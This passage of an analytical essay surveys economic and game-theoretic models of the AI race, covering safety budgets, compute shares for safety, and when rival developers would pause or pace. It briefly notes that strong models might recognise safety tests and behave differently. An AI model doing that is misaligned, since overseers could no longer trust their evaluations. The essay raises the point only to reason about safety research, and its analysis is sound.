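Their last result is that a race is more dangerous the more the loser's conduct affects the risk of disaster. Fast catch-up gives developers less reason to race, but it also increases the number of developers whose mistakes matter, because followers who are only months behind soon have dangerous capabilities of their own. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. Even excellent safeguards on the leader's models cannot prevent attacks made with a follower's.

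### Near and distant finish lines

The value of winning also depends on how far away the finish is. Han, Pereira and colleagues simulated 100 competing developers in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (2019). The developers tend to copy whichever behaviour earns most. Some always follow safety precautions, some never do, and others start safely and then copy their opponent's previous move. Unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast and save the cost of precautions, but they risk a disaster that wipes out their earnings. All developers earn small benefits at every step, and the first to finish wins a prize of 10,000.

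If the race has 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 per step, far more than the ordinary benefit of 4. With a 75% risk of disaster for developers who always skip precautions, 81% of the population ended up unsafe. If the race has a million steps, the prize is worth only 0.01 per step, and the unsafe share was between 13% and 20% in the two cases Han and colleagues show.

Unsafe behaviour can spread in the short race even when it leaves developers worse off on average. If everyone is unsafe, the prize comes 1.5 times as fast, so developers do better when everyone is safe only if the risk of disaster exceeds about 33%. But an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one, and shares it only with other unsafe developers. Against an even mix of opponents, it wins three times as many prizes as a safe developer, and 1.5 times as fast. Safety therefore spreads only if the risk is above about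 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers who copy the most successful become unsafe, even though they would earn more if everyone were safe.

If the ceiling is below the decisive level, the race resembles an endless one, because nobody ever reaches the great prize. Developers with a low *p* should behave like those in the million-step race, rewarding each other's caution while earning ordinary profits. Han and colleagues infer that advertising AGI as imminent could speed up the race and weaken safety. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly, since nobody in their model has false beliefs about the number of steps.

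The model also makes caution too attractive, because a disaster in it harms only the developer who skipped precautions. A shared catastrophe would ruin careful developers too, so their caution would protect them less, and unsafe behaviour could spread at even higher levels of risk.

### Would winning be decisive?

The size of the winner's advantage is an input to all of these models, but analysts disagree about it even when they assume there is no ceiling. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) surveys both sides.

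The case that winning the race would bring dominance starts with AI that improves AI. A country whose systems design better software and chips could widen its lead quickly, and could run as many copies of its best AI researchers as its computers allow. Its AI might then find and destroy a rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every missile. Either would remove the rival's nuclear deterrent, which now protects even a much weaker country from conquest.

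Sceptics doubt that a lead in AI would turn into power of this kind. The political scientist James Fearon argues that a rival could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others point out that brilliant designs still have to be procured and manufactured. Theft also limits the value of a lead, because a country that steals the leading model no longer needs to invent it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) concludes that the benefits of winning may be smaller than supporters of racing believe and the dangers much greater, so that racing is in nobody's interest.

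Much of the dispute is about whether the leader can turn its lead into lasting power before others catch up. Suppose a missile defence takes three years to build, and rivals match the leader's AI after six months. They then have two and a half years to design countermeasures with equally good AI. For the lead to be decisive, AI would have to shorten construction to less than six months, or the leader would have to stay ahead for three years. A ceiling makes staying ahead that long much harder, because the leader's AI stops improving while its rivals catch up. Without a ceiling, either could happen, and the measured lag of open models is weak evidence of how long a secret military lead would last.

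Katzke and Futerman accept that winning would be decisive, so they expect a race to raise the risks of war and of losing control of AI. They think a race would also endanger liberal democracy, so a democratic country could win and still lose much of what it wanted to protect. On this view, a large winner's advantage is no reason to race, because it increases the dangers of competing as well as the value of winning.

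In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Eric Drexler thinks one side might eventually dominate, but that no country can be confident of being that side. More efficient methods keep overturning forecasts based on computing power, and new weapons often perform unpredictably in real wars. Countries also don't know what their rivals have already stolen. Drexler's example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that went undetected inside critical American infrastructure for years.

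Drexler sees this uncertainty as a reason to cooperate. He fears that if it disappeared, a country that became sure it was losing might use nuclear weapons, perhaps exploding one at high altitude to destroy its rival's data centres without directly killing anyone. Strong evidence that there is no ceiling could therefore be most dangerous when it comes with strong evidence about who is ahead.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that doubt about superintelligence makes such an attack less likely for now. Governments have never seen a superintelligence and may dismiss the idea as science fiction. If they do, they will not start a war to prevent one. But a government that dismisses the idea is also likely to underestimate the risk of losing control of its own AI.

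## How much to spend on safety when the danger may never arrive

A developer that doubts AI will ever be dangerous has reason to spend less on safety, though the cut should be smaller than one might expect. Money spent on preventing a worldwide catastrophe buys nothing if a ceiling keeps capability below the decisive level, but the first few billion dollars can be worth spending even when the danger is unlikely.

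### A rule for one developer

Suppose a developer spends *s* billion dollars on preventing a catastrophe. With probability *p* there is no ceiling below the decisive level. In that case, without any safety spending, the chance of a catastrophe is *x*, and it would cost the developer *L*. Suppose also that every extra billion removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, so that spending *s* lowers it from *x* to *x*e^(−ks). The developer wants to minimise its spending plus its expected loss:

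s + p × x × e^(−ks) × L

It should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. That happens when kpxLe^(−ks) = 1, which gives

s = ln(kpxL)/k

For illustration, let *x* be 0.2, *L* be $500 billion and *k* be 0.5 per billion dollars, so that each billion removes about 39% of the remaining risk. The table also gives the budget for a loss ten times larger, which might be closer to the loss to society as a whole.

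| *p* | Budget, counting the developer's loss | Risk left if there is no ceiling | Budget, counting a tenfold loss | Risk left if there is no ceiling |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | $7.8bn | 0.4% | $12.4bn | 0.04% |
| 0.5 | $6.4bn | 0.8% | $11.0bn | 0.08% |
| 0.1 | $3.2bn | 4% | $7.8bn | 0.4% |
| 0.02 | nothing | 20% | $4.6bn | 2% |

When *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the developer's budget only halves, a cut of $3.2 billion. The larger budget falls by the same amount, which is less than a third of it. But if the sceptical developer is wrong about the ceiling, it faces a 4% risk of catastrophe instead of 0.8%, five times as high.

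The gap between the two budgets is an ordinary market failure. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, however much damage it does to others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less reason to pay for safety when harms are spread over many people, come late or are hard to trace.

The budget also depends on *k*, which nobody has measured. At a *p* of 0.5, the developer should spend $18.3 billion if each billion removed only about 5% of the remaining risk, but nothing if each billion removed only about 2%. Weak safety research can therefore justify a larger budget or none at all, and two developers with the same *p* may disagree about safety spending because one thinks the research doesn't work.

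None of this applies to familiar harms such as fraud and bad advice, which are worth preventing whatever the value of *p*. Competition may even help prevent them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety is hard to separate from product quality, so fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident. It argues that catastrophic risks are more neglected, and cites reports that leading companies have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

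### What a whole country should spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the same kind of curve to calculate an AI safety budget for the United States. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

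In the central case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Even so, the country should spend 15.8% of GDP each year for the ten years. This figure excludes any value placed on future generations. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

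Jones does not separate doubt about the ceiling from doubt about the danger, but the 1% can stand for *p* multiplied by *x*. If *x*, the chance of catastrophe without a ceiling, is 2%, the budget is 23.2% of GDP when *p* is 1, 15.8% when *p* is 0.5 and 8.3% when *p* is 0.25. Each halving of *p* cuts the budget by about 7.5 percentage points, much as each fivefold fall cut the developer's budget by $3.2 billion. When *p* is 0.05, the country should spend nothing.

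Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. But it was zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Someone who is confident that the capability ceiling is low and doubts that safety research reduces risk much can therefore accept the model and still oppose the spending.

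The least certain input is again what the money would achieve. One per cent of American GDP is roughly $300 billion a year, and a young research field probably could not spend that much well at short notice. The result gives stronger support for a very large effort against a serious risk than for any particular sum.

The best annual safety budget also depends on how far away the danger is. It is 16.9% of GDP if the danger is five years away and 10.2% if it is twenty years away, though the country spends more in total in the second case because it pays for longer.

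### Before or after the news about the ceiling

The developer might prefer to set its budget after it learns whether there is a ceiling. With *p* at 0.5, spending $6.4 billion now leaves an expected loss of $2 billion, for a total cost of $8.4 billion. If the developer waits and learns that there is no ceiling, it should spend $7.8 billion, which also leaves an expected loss of $2 billion, for a total of $9.8 billion. It bears that cost only half the time, so waiting costs $4.9 billion on average.

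The saving depends on late research being as effective as early research. If a dollar spent after the news achieves only half as much, waiting also costs $8.4 billion, which eliminates the saving. The developer will need to spend the late dollars only with probability *p*, so it should wait if they are more than *p* times as effective as early ones. Late research must therefore be more than 10% as effective to justify waiting when *p* is 0.1, and more than 90% as effective when *p* is 0.9.

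Money spent late on safety may achieve very little, because some research takes years whatever the budget. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models this with a formula in which half of a lab's safety learning needs only time, while the other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power that goes to safety. Under this formula, a lab that puts 5% of its computing power into safety would have to raise that share to 45% to learn as much in six months as it otherwise would in a year. The formula is an assumption, but a reasonable one for work that needs long experiments and many failed attempts.

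The news may also come too late. If the only proof that there is no ceiling below the decisive level is an AI model that has reached that level, much as in the GATE model, then safety research that starts after the news cannot prevent a catastrophe caused by that AI model. In that case, even a developer with a low *p* should spend on safety in advance.

There is also a good argument for waiting, which is that methods developed on weak models may not work on strong ones, which might behave differently or recognise the tests. Suppose only 40% of today's research carries over to models near the decisive level, and research done later in a hurry is half as effective as careful work on the right models. A late dollar then achieves 1.25 times as much as an early one, so the developer should wait even if there is certainly no ceiling. This argument is weaker for protections that any strong model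 would need, such as a secure data centre, so a developer could build those first.

Gan favors spending early on safety unless safety research quickly becomes more productive as AI models improve. Gan models one lab during a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge gained early reduces the danger in every later month. In the central case, the lab lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% by diverting compute from customers to safety, most heavily at the start. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received during the period. If the chance of catastrophe without this policy is 25% instead, the policy lowers it to 14%.

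In earlier economic models, including one by Jones from 2016, society shifts resources towards safety later, as it gets richer. Gan gets the opposite result, partly by assuming that the danger ends with the takeoff period, which leaves little for late research to protect. Gan also finds that a lab loses little by committing a fixed share of its resources to safety before it knows how well the research works. The exception is safety work that also makes AI models more capable, since it may make the danger arrive sooner.

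### When safety costs speed

Safety work takes money, and it also slows a developer relative to its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gives the classic model of this problem. Each of *n* teams has a randomly chosen capability between 0 and μ and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams.

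Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. By lowering its safety level slightly, a team raises its chance of winning by 1/μ for each unit of safety it gives up, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. But it also adds to the risk in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses

s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If *e* falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution, while five still run a 60% risk.

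A ceiling that lets the losers catch up would lower *e* and so make the race safer. Doubt about whether the prize exists would not make it safer, because *p* cancels out, as in Abraham and colleagues' model. A sceptical developer in this race would cut its safety work as far as a confident one. In the one-developer rule, by contrast, *p* matters because the developer loses the money whether or not there is a ceiling.

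Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams, an *e* of 1 and a μ of 2, no team takes any risk if none knows its own capability or the other's. The chance of disaster is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both. In 2013 it seemed realistic to assume that teams didn't know their capabilities, because researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Scaling laws have since removed some of that ignorance. The result fits the exception that Emery-Xu and colleagues found for highly decisive races, because the team with the highest score always wins in this model.

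### Racing for a prize with negative value

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes a race in which companies cut their precautions until winning has almost no net value. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that competition can push companies past that point. In its model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and each shifts resources towards speed as more companies enter. Above a critical number of companies, they all keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

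Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that firms do this "because other firms are racing". As in Tan's "suicide region", dropping out would not protect a firm from a catastrophe. For illustration, suppose a firm would lose 100 in a catastrophe and gain 60 by winning safely. If it stays out, its rivals have a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, so it expects to lose 40. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 45%, but the firm has a one-in-four chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, so it expects to lose about 37. Joining is therefore better than staying out, although the firm would still expect to lose 12 even if it were certain to win whenever there was no catastrophe.

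More money always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on safety depends on whether the number of competitors is above or below the critical number. Below it, firms may use extra resources for safety as well as speed, so restricting their computing power could make the race more dangerous. The paper also makes a case for a public AI project that puts safety first, because private firms might respond by being more careful.

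A single firm can have a similar effect. If it credibly commits to more safety and less speed, its rivals should slow down too, presumably because they need less speed to keep up, and all of them may be better off. The commitment has to be hard to reverse, because rivals would have no reason to slow down if the firm could secretly move its safety staff to capability work next month.

Other models give different results for the effect of competition. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who do not know how much unsafe activity would threaten everyone's survival. Adding a second player creates the danger, but adding more makes the group less reckless. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may deploy AI too early because each wants to be first, or too late because each prefers to learn from its rivals' experiments.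 Whether the warning about crowded markets holds therefore depends on how firms compete, and nobody has tested these models against data from AI companies.

### Why a larger safety share may achieve little

Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing labs in the same takeoff period. Each lab spends 5% of its compute on safety, chooses how much to spend on capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers. When the labs race, they choose to spend 50% on research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same research share for all three to maximise their joint value, they would finish in 69 months, with about a 6% chance of catastrophe.

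The difference comes from what each lab gains by finishing a month earlier. Acting together, the labs would accept another month's delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard (the hazard rate added up over time) by 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab would require a reduction of about 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 covers the ordinary loss from delay, and 0.5 arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates. The remaining 7.5 is the value of a better chance at the commercial prize.

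Raising the safety share does not remove that incentive. The table shows what happens if every lab has to put more compute into safety.

| Compute for safety | Compute for capability research, racing labs | Chance of catastrophe, racing labs | Chance of catastrophe, common rule |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

With a quarter of their compute in safety, the labs feel safe enough to put all the rest into capability research and leave none for customers. If they had kept capability research at 50%, the risk would be about 46% under the paper's equations. Speeding up therefore cancels roughly a quarter of the benefit. The much lower risks under the common rule come almost entirely from going slowly.

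One cautious lab does not achieve much by itself either. If it cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%. The rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. At the central values they do not react to a very small cut, and with a smaller prize they would speed up. Commitment looks less promising here than in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model.

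Most of the inputs are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes the safety share, the growth of compute, the size of the prize, the way danger rises with capability and the 50% research share. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose that 50%, so the model can't show that labs really race this hard. It also fixes safety spending in advance, so it doesn't predict how much labs would choose to spend.

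Two of these choices matter a great deal: how long the labs can delay and how high the danger is at full speed. The common rule puts only 0.06% of compute into capability research, which is close to a pause. If the labs could delay by at most 12 months, perhaps because of a foreign rival, the best common rule would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe. If the danger at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a much smaller gain.

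All these figures also assume that capability keeps rising to the end of the takeoff period. For someone who gives that a 50% chance, the overall risk would be 37.5% with ordinary safety spending and about 27% with a quarter of compute spent on safety. Speed would still matter more than the share spent on safety. For that reason, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which studies when two firms would both choose to pause, may be as relevant to safety as any budget.

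### What developers actually spend

Few developers publish a safety budget, but Anthropic describes how it tracks its use of compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers only that week, and Anthropic expects its figures to change if developers agree to pace frontier AI development.

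Safety's share of the company's total compute is smaller. Gan calculates from Anthropic's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. If research and development took about 73%, safety would have used a little over 4% of the total, close to the 5% in Gan's models. These figures come from different periods and measure different things, so the match is rough.

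The same accounts bear on whether compute for more safety work should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their services now, while taking it from capability research makes them wait longer for better models and for the compute that research will eventually free up. Gan finds that when capability research already uses more than about 64% of compute, cutting it causes so little delay that customers lose less than if their own compute were cut. On Anthropic's figures, extra safety compute should come at least partly from capability research.

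Developers and researchers have proposed much larger shares. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured so far to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Neither figure is directly comparable with Anthropic's 6%, because OpenAI's was a share of a fixed stock of compute and Bengio's includes ethical use.

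Monitoring further complicates the comparison, because a company could use it to raise its safety share sharply without doing any more research. In August 2026 OpenAI said that its new safety monitoring added about 20% to compute use (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Monitoring lowers the chance of harm, so it counts as safety spending, but it may produce no knowledge that would protect a stronger model later.

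Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job on their chips and publish how much compute goes to each use. In their example, pacing cuts the share for capability research from 66% to 20%. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. An error of 6 percentage points would be small compared with that cut, but as large as the entire safety share Anthropic reported.

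## When competitors can agree, or choose, to slow down

In Gan's model of three racing labs, a common rule that slowed all of them lowered the chance of catastrophe far more than a larger safety share did. Gan imposed the rule, but real developers would have to agree on one, or each would have to find slowing down worthwhile as long as the others did the same. *Racing to Ruin* recounts that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they favoured a pause if every competitor joined, though Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

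### What a pause buys

Developers learn about the ceiling mainly by training larger models, so they would learn little about it if they all paused. A better reason to pause is to gain time for safety work. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates two sources of danger. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. State hazard comes from having the current models in the world, and it adds up for as long as they are there. A pause stops only the step hazard. If developers spend the pause serving customers and do no safety research, they face the same dangerous steps later, after extra months of state hazard.

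If labs do safety research while they wait, the benefit depends on how productive that research is. In Gan's scenario, a lab that put all its computing power into safety would halve the hazard every 2.9 months, so six months would cut it to about a quarter. If the research were half as productive, six months would cut it only to about half. Waiting also frees computing power for safety and customers. A lab's computing power quadruples in a year, so a lab that starts a year late can match the usual pace of progress with an eighth of its computing power instead of half.

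States that wait can also learn how to use a technology they could already deploy. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states competing for a decisive strategic advantage. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. Its knowledge may improve between periods, and a state that fully masters the technology can win without risk. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by *e*, the enmity between the two, which is less than 1.

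Suppose the states are level, enmity is 0.3, and deploying the weaker version has a 50% chance of ending the race, whether in victory or in disaster. If both wait for mastery, each has a 50% chance of losing, so its expected loss is 0.15. Deploying now would avoid half of that loss, or 0.075, so a state should wait if the chance of disaster is at least 7.5%. If enmity is 0.6, it should wait only if the chance is at least 15%.

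Modest improvements in safety can end this restraint. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, where one state starts ahead, neither state deploys its most powerful version in the most cautious equilibrium if doing so carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. If the risk is below about 17%, both deploy it at every stage. Reducing the risk from just above 20% to just below 17% therefore makes a disaster more likely overall.

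How much risk a state takes also depends on its position relative to its rivals. When enmity is high, a state that is behind but still has a fair chance of winning may gamble on an AI system it barely understands. If it caught up, it would be more careful, because it could then get the same performance at less risk. A state too far behind to win has no reason to gamble.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

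In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when two firms would keep to a safe speed without a government or contract forcing them to. In their model, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster could end both firms' profits for good, and the risk may grow as the firm gets further ahead of the threshold.

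A firm with capability *A*, whose rival has capability *B*, earns profits at the rate

exp(αA − βB)

where α is larger than β. Suppose α is 0.3, β is 0.2 and *g* is 0.5, with time in years. If both firms race, each firm's own progress adds 30% a year to its profits and its rival's progress takes away 20%, so both firms' profits grow by 10% a year. If both pace at the speed of the safety threshold, their profits grow by 5% a year without any danger. Racing together therefore gains each firm five percentage points of growth, and both are at least as well off pacing if the hazard is 5% a year or more. In general, joint pacing is at least as good as joint racing if the hazard is at least

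(1 − g)(α − β)

This formula assumes a constant hazard. In reality, the hazard would probably rise as the firms moved further above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh therefore define the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly as much as it is under the real, changing one. If *R* is the value of joint racing, measured in years of current profit, and *r* is the discount rate, then

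λ_eff = 1/R − (r − α + β)

Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises by one percentage point for every year of racing. With a discount rate of 15%, *R* is about 8.8 and the effective hazard is about 6.4%, so both firms prefer pacing. With a discount rate of 30%, the effective hazard is about 3.7% and both prefer racing, because they care less about the later, more dangerous years. Two firms that agree on all the risks may therefore still race if their investors are impatient.

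### When firms will actually pace

Two firms may race even when both would prefer to coordinate their pace, because each might gain by speeding up alone or fear that the other will. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria in which each firm's speed depends only on the two firms' capabilities and the safety threshold.

Under the racing strategy, a firm always moves at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, its speed depends on where it stands relative to its rival and the safety threshold. A firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader may race for a while, then pauses to let its rival and the threshold catch up, unless it does better by never waiting. Once the firms are level, they race up to the threshold and then move with it. If they are slightly above it, both pause until it reaches them. If they are far above it, they race.

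With a constant hazard of 10% and a discount rate of 15%, the two equally advanced firms in the example should pause only if the safety threshold will reach them within about 3.2 years. If it will take longer, they do better to keep racing, because during a pause their profits would not grow and the danger would continue. Firms that intend to hold back therefore have to start before safety research falls too far behind.

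The table shows which strategies are equilibria in the example. Values are in years of current profit.

| Hazard above the threshold | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Strategy that is an equilibrium |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 3% | 12.5 | 10 | Racing |
| 6% | 9.1 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
| 10% | 6.7 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
| 20% | 4.0 | 10 | Pacing |

The lower boundary is the 5% at which joint pacing becomes as good as joint racing. Below it, either firm would gain by racing away from the threshold. (Fudenberg and Koh prove that nonstop racing is then the only possible outcome if firms are impatient enough. In the example, the discount rate and the hazard would have to add up to more than 130% a year, so more patient firms might still manage some partial restraint.)

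The upper boundary is (1 − *g*)α, or 15% in the example. If a firm on the threshold is slightly ahead of a rival that always races, slowing to the speed of the threshold loses it 15 percentage points of profit growth, half of the 30 that its own progress would add. The rival's progress hurts it equally either way. But slowing lets the firm avoid the hazard until the rival catches up, so above 15% it gains by slowing down even if the rival never does.

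Between the two boundaries, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. A firm cannot bring about joint pacing just by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced. But the firms can sustain joint pacing by threatening to race forever once either of them departs from it. If the hazard never exceeds the upper boundary, this threat is credible, and it works exactly when both firms prefer joint pacing. In Tan's model, by contrast, a worse catastrophe does not deter a country from deploying, because its rival will deploy whatever the country does.

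Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. With a constant hazard, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the boundaries from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows with distance past the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms. The firms then get ahead of the threshold so slowly that racing adds little danger.

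### Progress that rivals cannot see

The threat works because each firm sees at once when the other speeds up. But developers use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag during which a firm's newest capabilities are hidden from its rival and bring neither profit nor danger. A firm that cheats can race for the whole lag before its rival responds. If the rival then races too, the firm that cheated keeps its lead and the extra profit from it until a disaster occurs.

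With the example's numbers, the equations imply that pacing survives a lag of up to about one year if the hazard is 6%, two years if it is 7% and almost six years if it is 10%. Above 15%, pacing survives any lag. These limits look long compared with the months a developer might keep a model private, but they depend on the speed of the race. If everything in the example happened ten times as fast, including the growth in profits, the danger and the discounting, the one-year limit would shrink to about five weeks. Hidden progress would therefore threaten pacing most if AI began to speed up its own development.

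With a lag, joint racing is also an equilibrium at every level of danger, at least under the looser definition that Fudenberg and Koh use for this case. A firm level with a racing rival cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, because the rival will still move above the threshold.

One paper concludes that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting in an outside evaluator such as METR. This seems right for firms that already want to slow down. If the hazard is below 5%, no amount of openness makes firms slow down.

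### What a ceiling would change

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can improve their AI forever. *Racing to Ruin*, their companion paper, comes closest to modelling a ceiling, with an example in which the extra profit from each further step shrinks towards zero. In that example, stopping is permanent, and the danger ends once both firms have stopped. Each firm compares the percentage by which further progress would raise its profits with the hazard of making that progress, so both eventually stop as profits level off. In the simplest version, two rivals who can see each other stop exactly where a monopolist would.

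The effect of a true ceiling on the pacing model is inferred here. Suppose both firms know of a ceiling two years ahead at full speed, and the hazard is still constant whenever they are above the safety threshold. They reach the ceiling in four years if they pace and in two if they race, but racing leaves them in danger for two more years, until the safety threshold rises to the ceiling. After that, they are as capable and as safe as if they had paced, so racing gains them only a few years of slightly higher profits. Joint pacing is then better if the hazard is above about 0.7%, compared with 5% without a ceiling. If the ceiling is five years ahead, pacing is better above about 1.6%.

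But a ceiling also limits how far above the threshold the firms can get, which caps the hazard if the hazard grows with that distance. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily as the firms race. Without a ceiling, joint pacing is better if the hazard rises by more than about 0.7 percentage points a year. With a ceiling five years ahead, the break-even rate is almost the same, because the ceiling reduces both the gain from racing and the danger, and these effects nearly cancel.

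If the firms do not know whether there is a ceiling, their choice also depends on *p*, the probability that there is none. Suppose they must choose once between joint racing and joint pacing. If there is no ceiling, a constant hazard applies. If there is one, it is two years ahead and keeps AI below the decisive level, so pacing prevents nothing and racing is better by about 0.17 years of current profit. At a hazard of 10%, pacing is better by 3.3 years of profit when there is no ceiling, so the firms should pace if *p* is above about 5%. At a hazard of 6%, the threshold is about 16%. At 3%, racing is better whether or not there is a ceiling, and its advantage grows with *p*.

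A stronger belief that AI progress will continue can therefore move firms towards restraint as well as towards racing. It favours restraint if the hazard of outrunning safety research is larger than the extra profit growth both firms would get from racing. Even then, each firm will hold back only if it expects the other to do the same and can find out soon enough if it doesn't.

### More firms, lower standards and larger stakes

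Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms. Adding rivals can strengthen the firms' common interest in slowing down. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits by 30% a year and each rival's progress lowers them by 10%. If all of them race, profits grow by 20% a year with two firms but by only 10% with three. With *g* at 0.5, the hazard above which they would all be better off pacing falls from 10% to 5%. But each firm must also watch more rivals, and one defector can be enough to restart the race.

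Other models also give conflicting results on how the number of competitors affects recklessness. In Polborn's model, the gain from being slightly more reckless than everyone else is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of players. This is 0.25 with two players and 0.16 with five, because a small advantage is less likely to decide a contest with more players. A model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, including Polborn, gives the opposite result. It seems closer to the situation of AI developers, who have to divide scarce chips and staff between speed and safety.

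Unequal standards are a more serious problem. In Polborn's model, the player who cares most about winning, relative to the harm from a disaster, determines how reckless everyone is. The others gain nothing from being more careful, because the least careful player has already set the level of danger. Similarly, if one firm in the pacing example puts the hazard at 10% and the other at 3%, the second prefers to race, and the first, knowing this, should race too. Firms may therefore have to agree on how great the danger is before they can agree on how fast to go.

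Fudenberg and Koh's firms also care only about profits, which makes them less cautious than society would want. At a constant hazard of 4% a year, both would rather race, although this gives a 33% chance of disaster within ten years. They would prefer pacing if they also counted harm to other people equal to about 5.3 years of current profit, a tiny sum for a worldwide catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that counted social losses would find pacing easier to sustain.

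Firms that care only about profits may also cooperate in a dangerous way. With a hazard of 10% and a discount rate of 15%, the two firms could both earn more by taking turns developing above the safety threshold than by pacing. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita thinks firms may also support regulation, because common limits relieve them of the pressure to sacrifice safety.

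### Checking that others have slowed down

If firms cannot tell whether a rival has stopped, each has a reason to wait for the other to go first. *Racing to Ruin* models a race in which a firm that stops loses profits to its rival and remains exposed to disaster until the rival notices and stops too. If noticing takes long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever and disaster is certain. If it is quick enough, and profits meet a further condition, both always stop eventually. But each would still rather stop second, so they overshoot by an amount roughly proportional to the delay in noticing.

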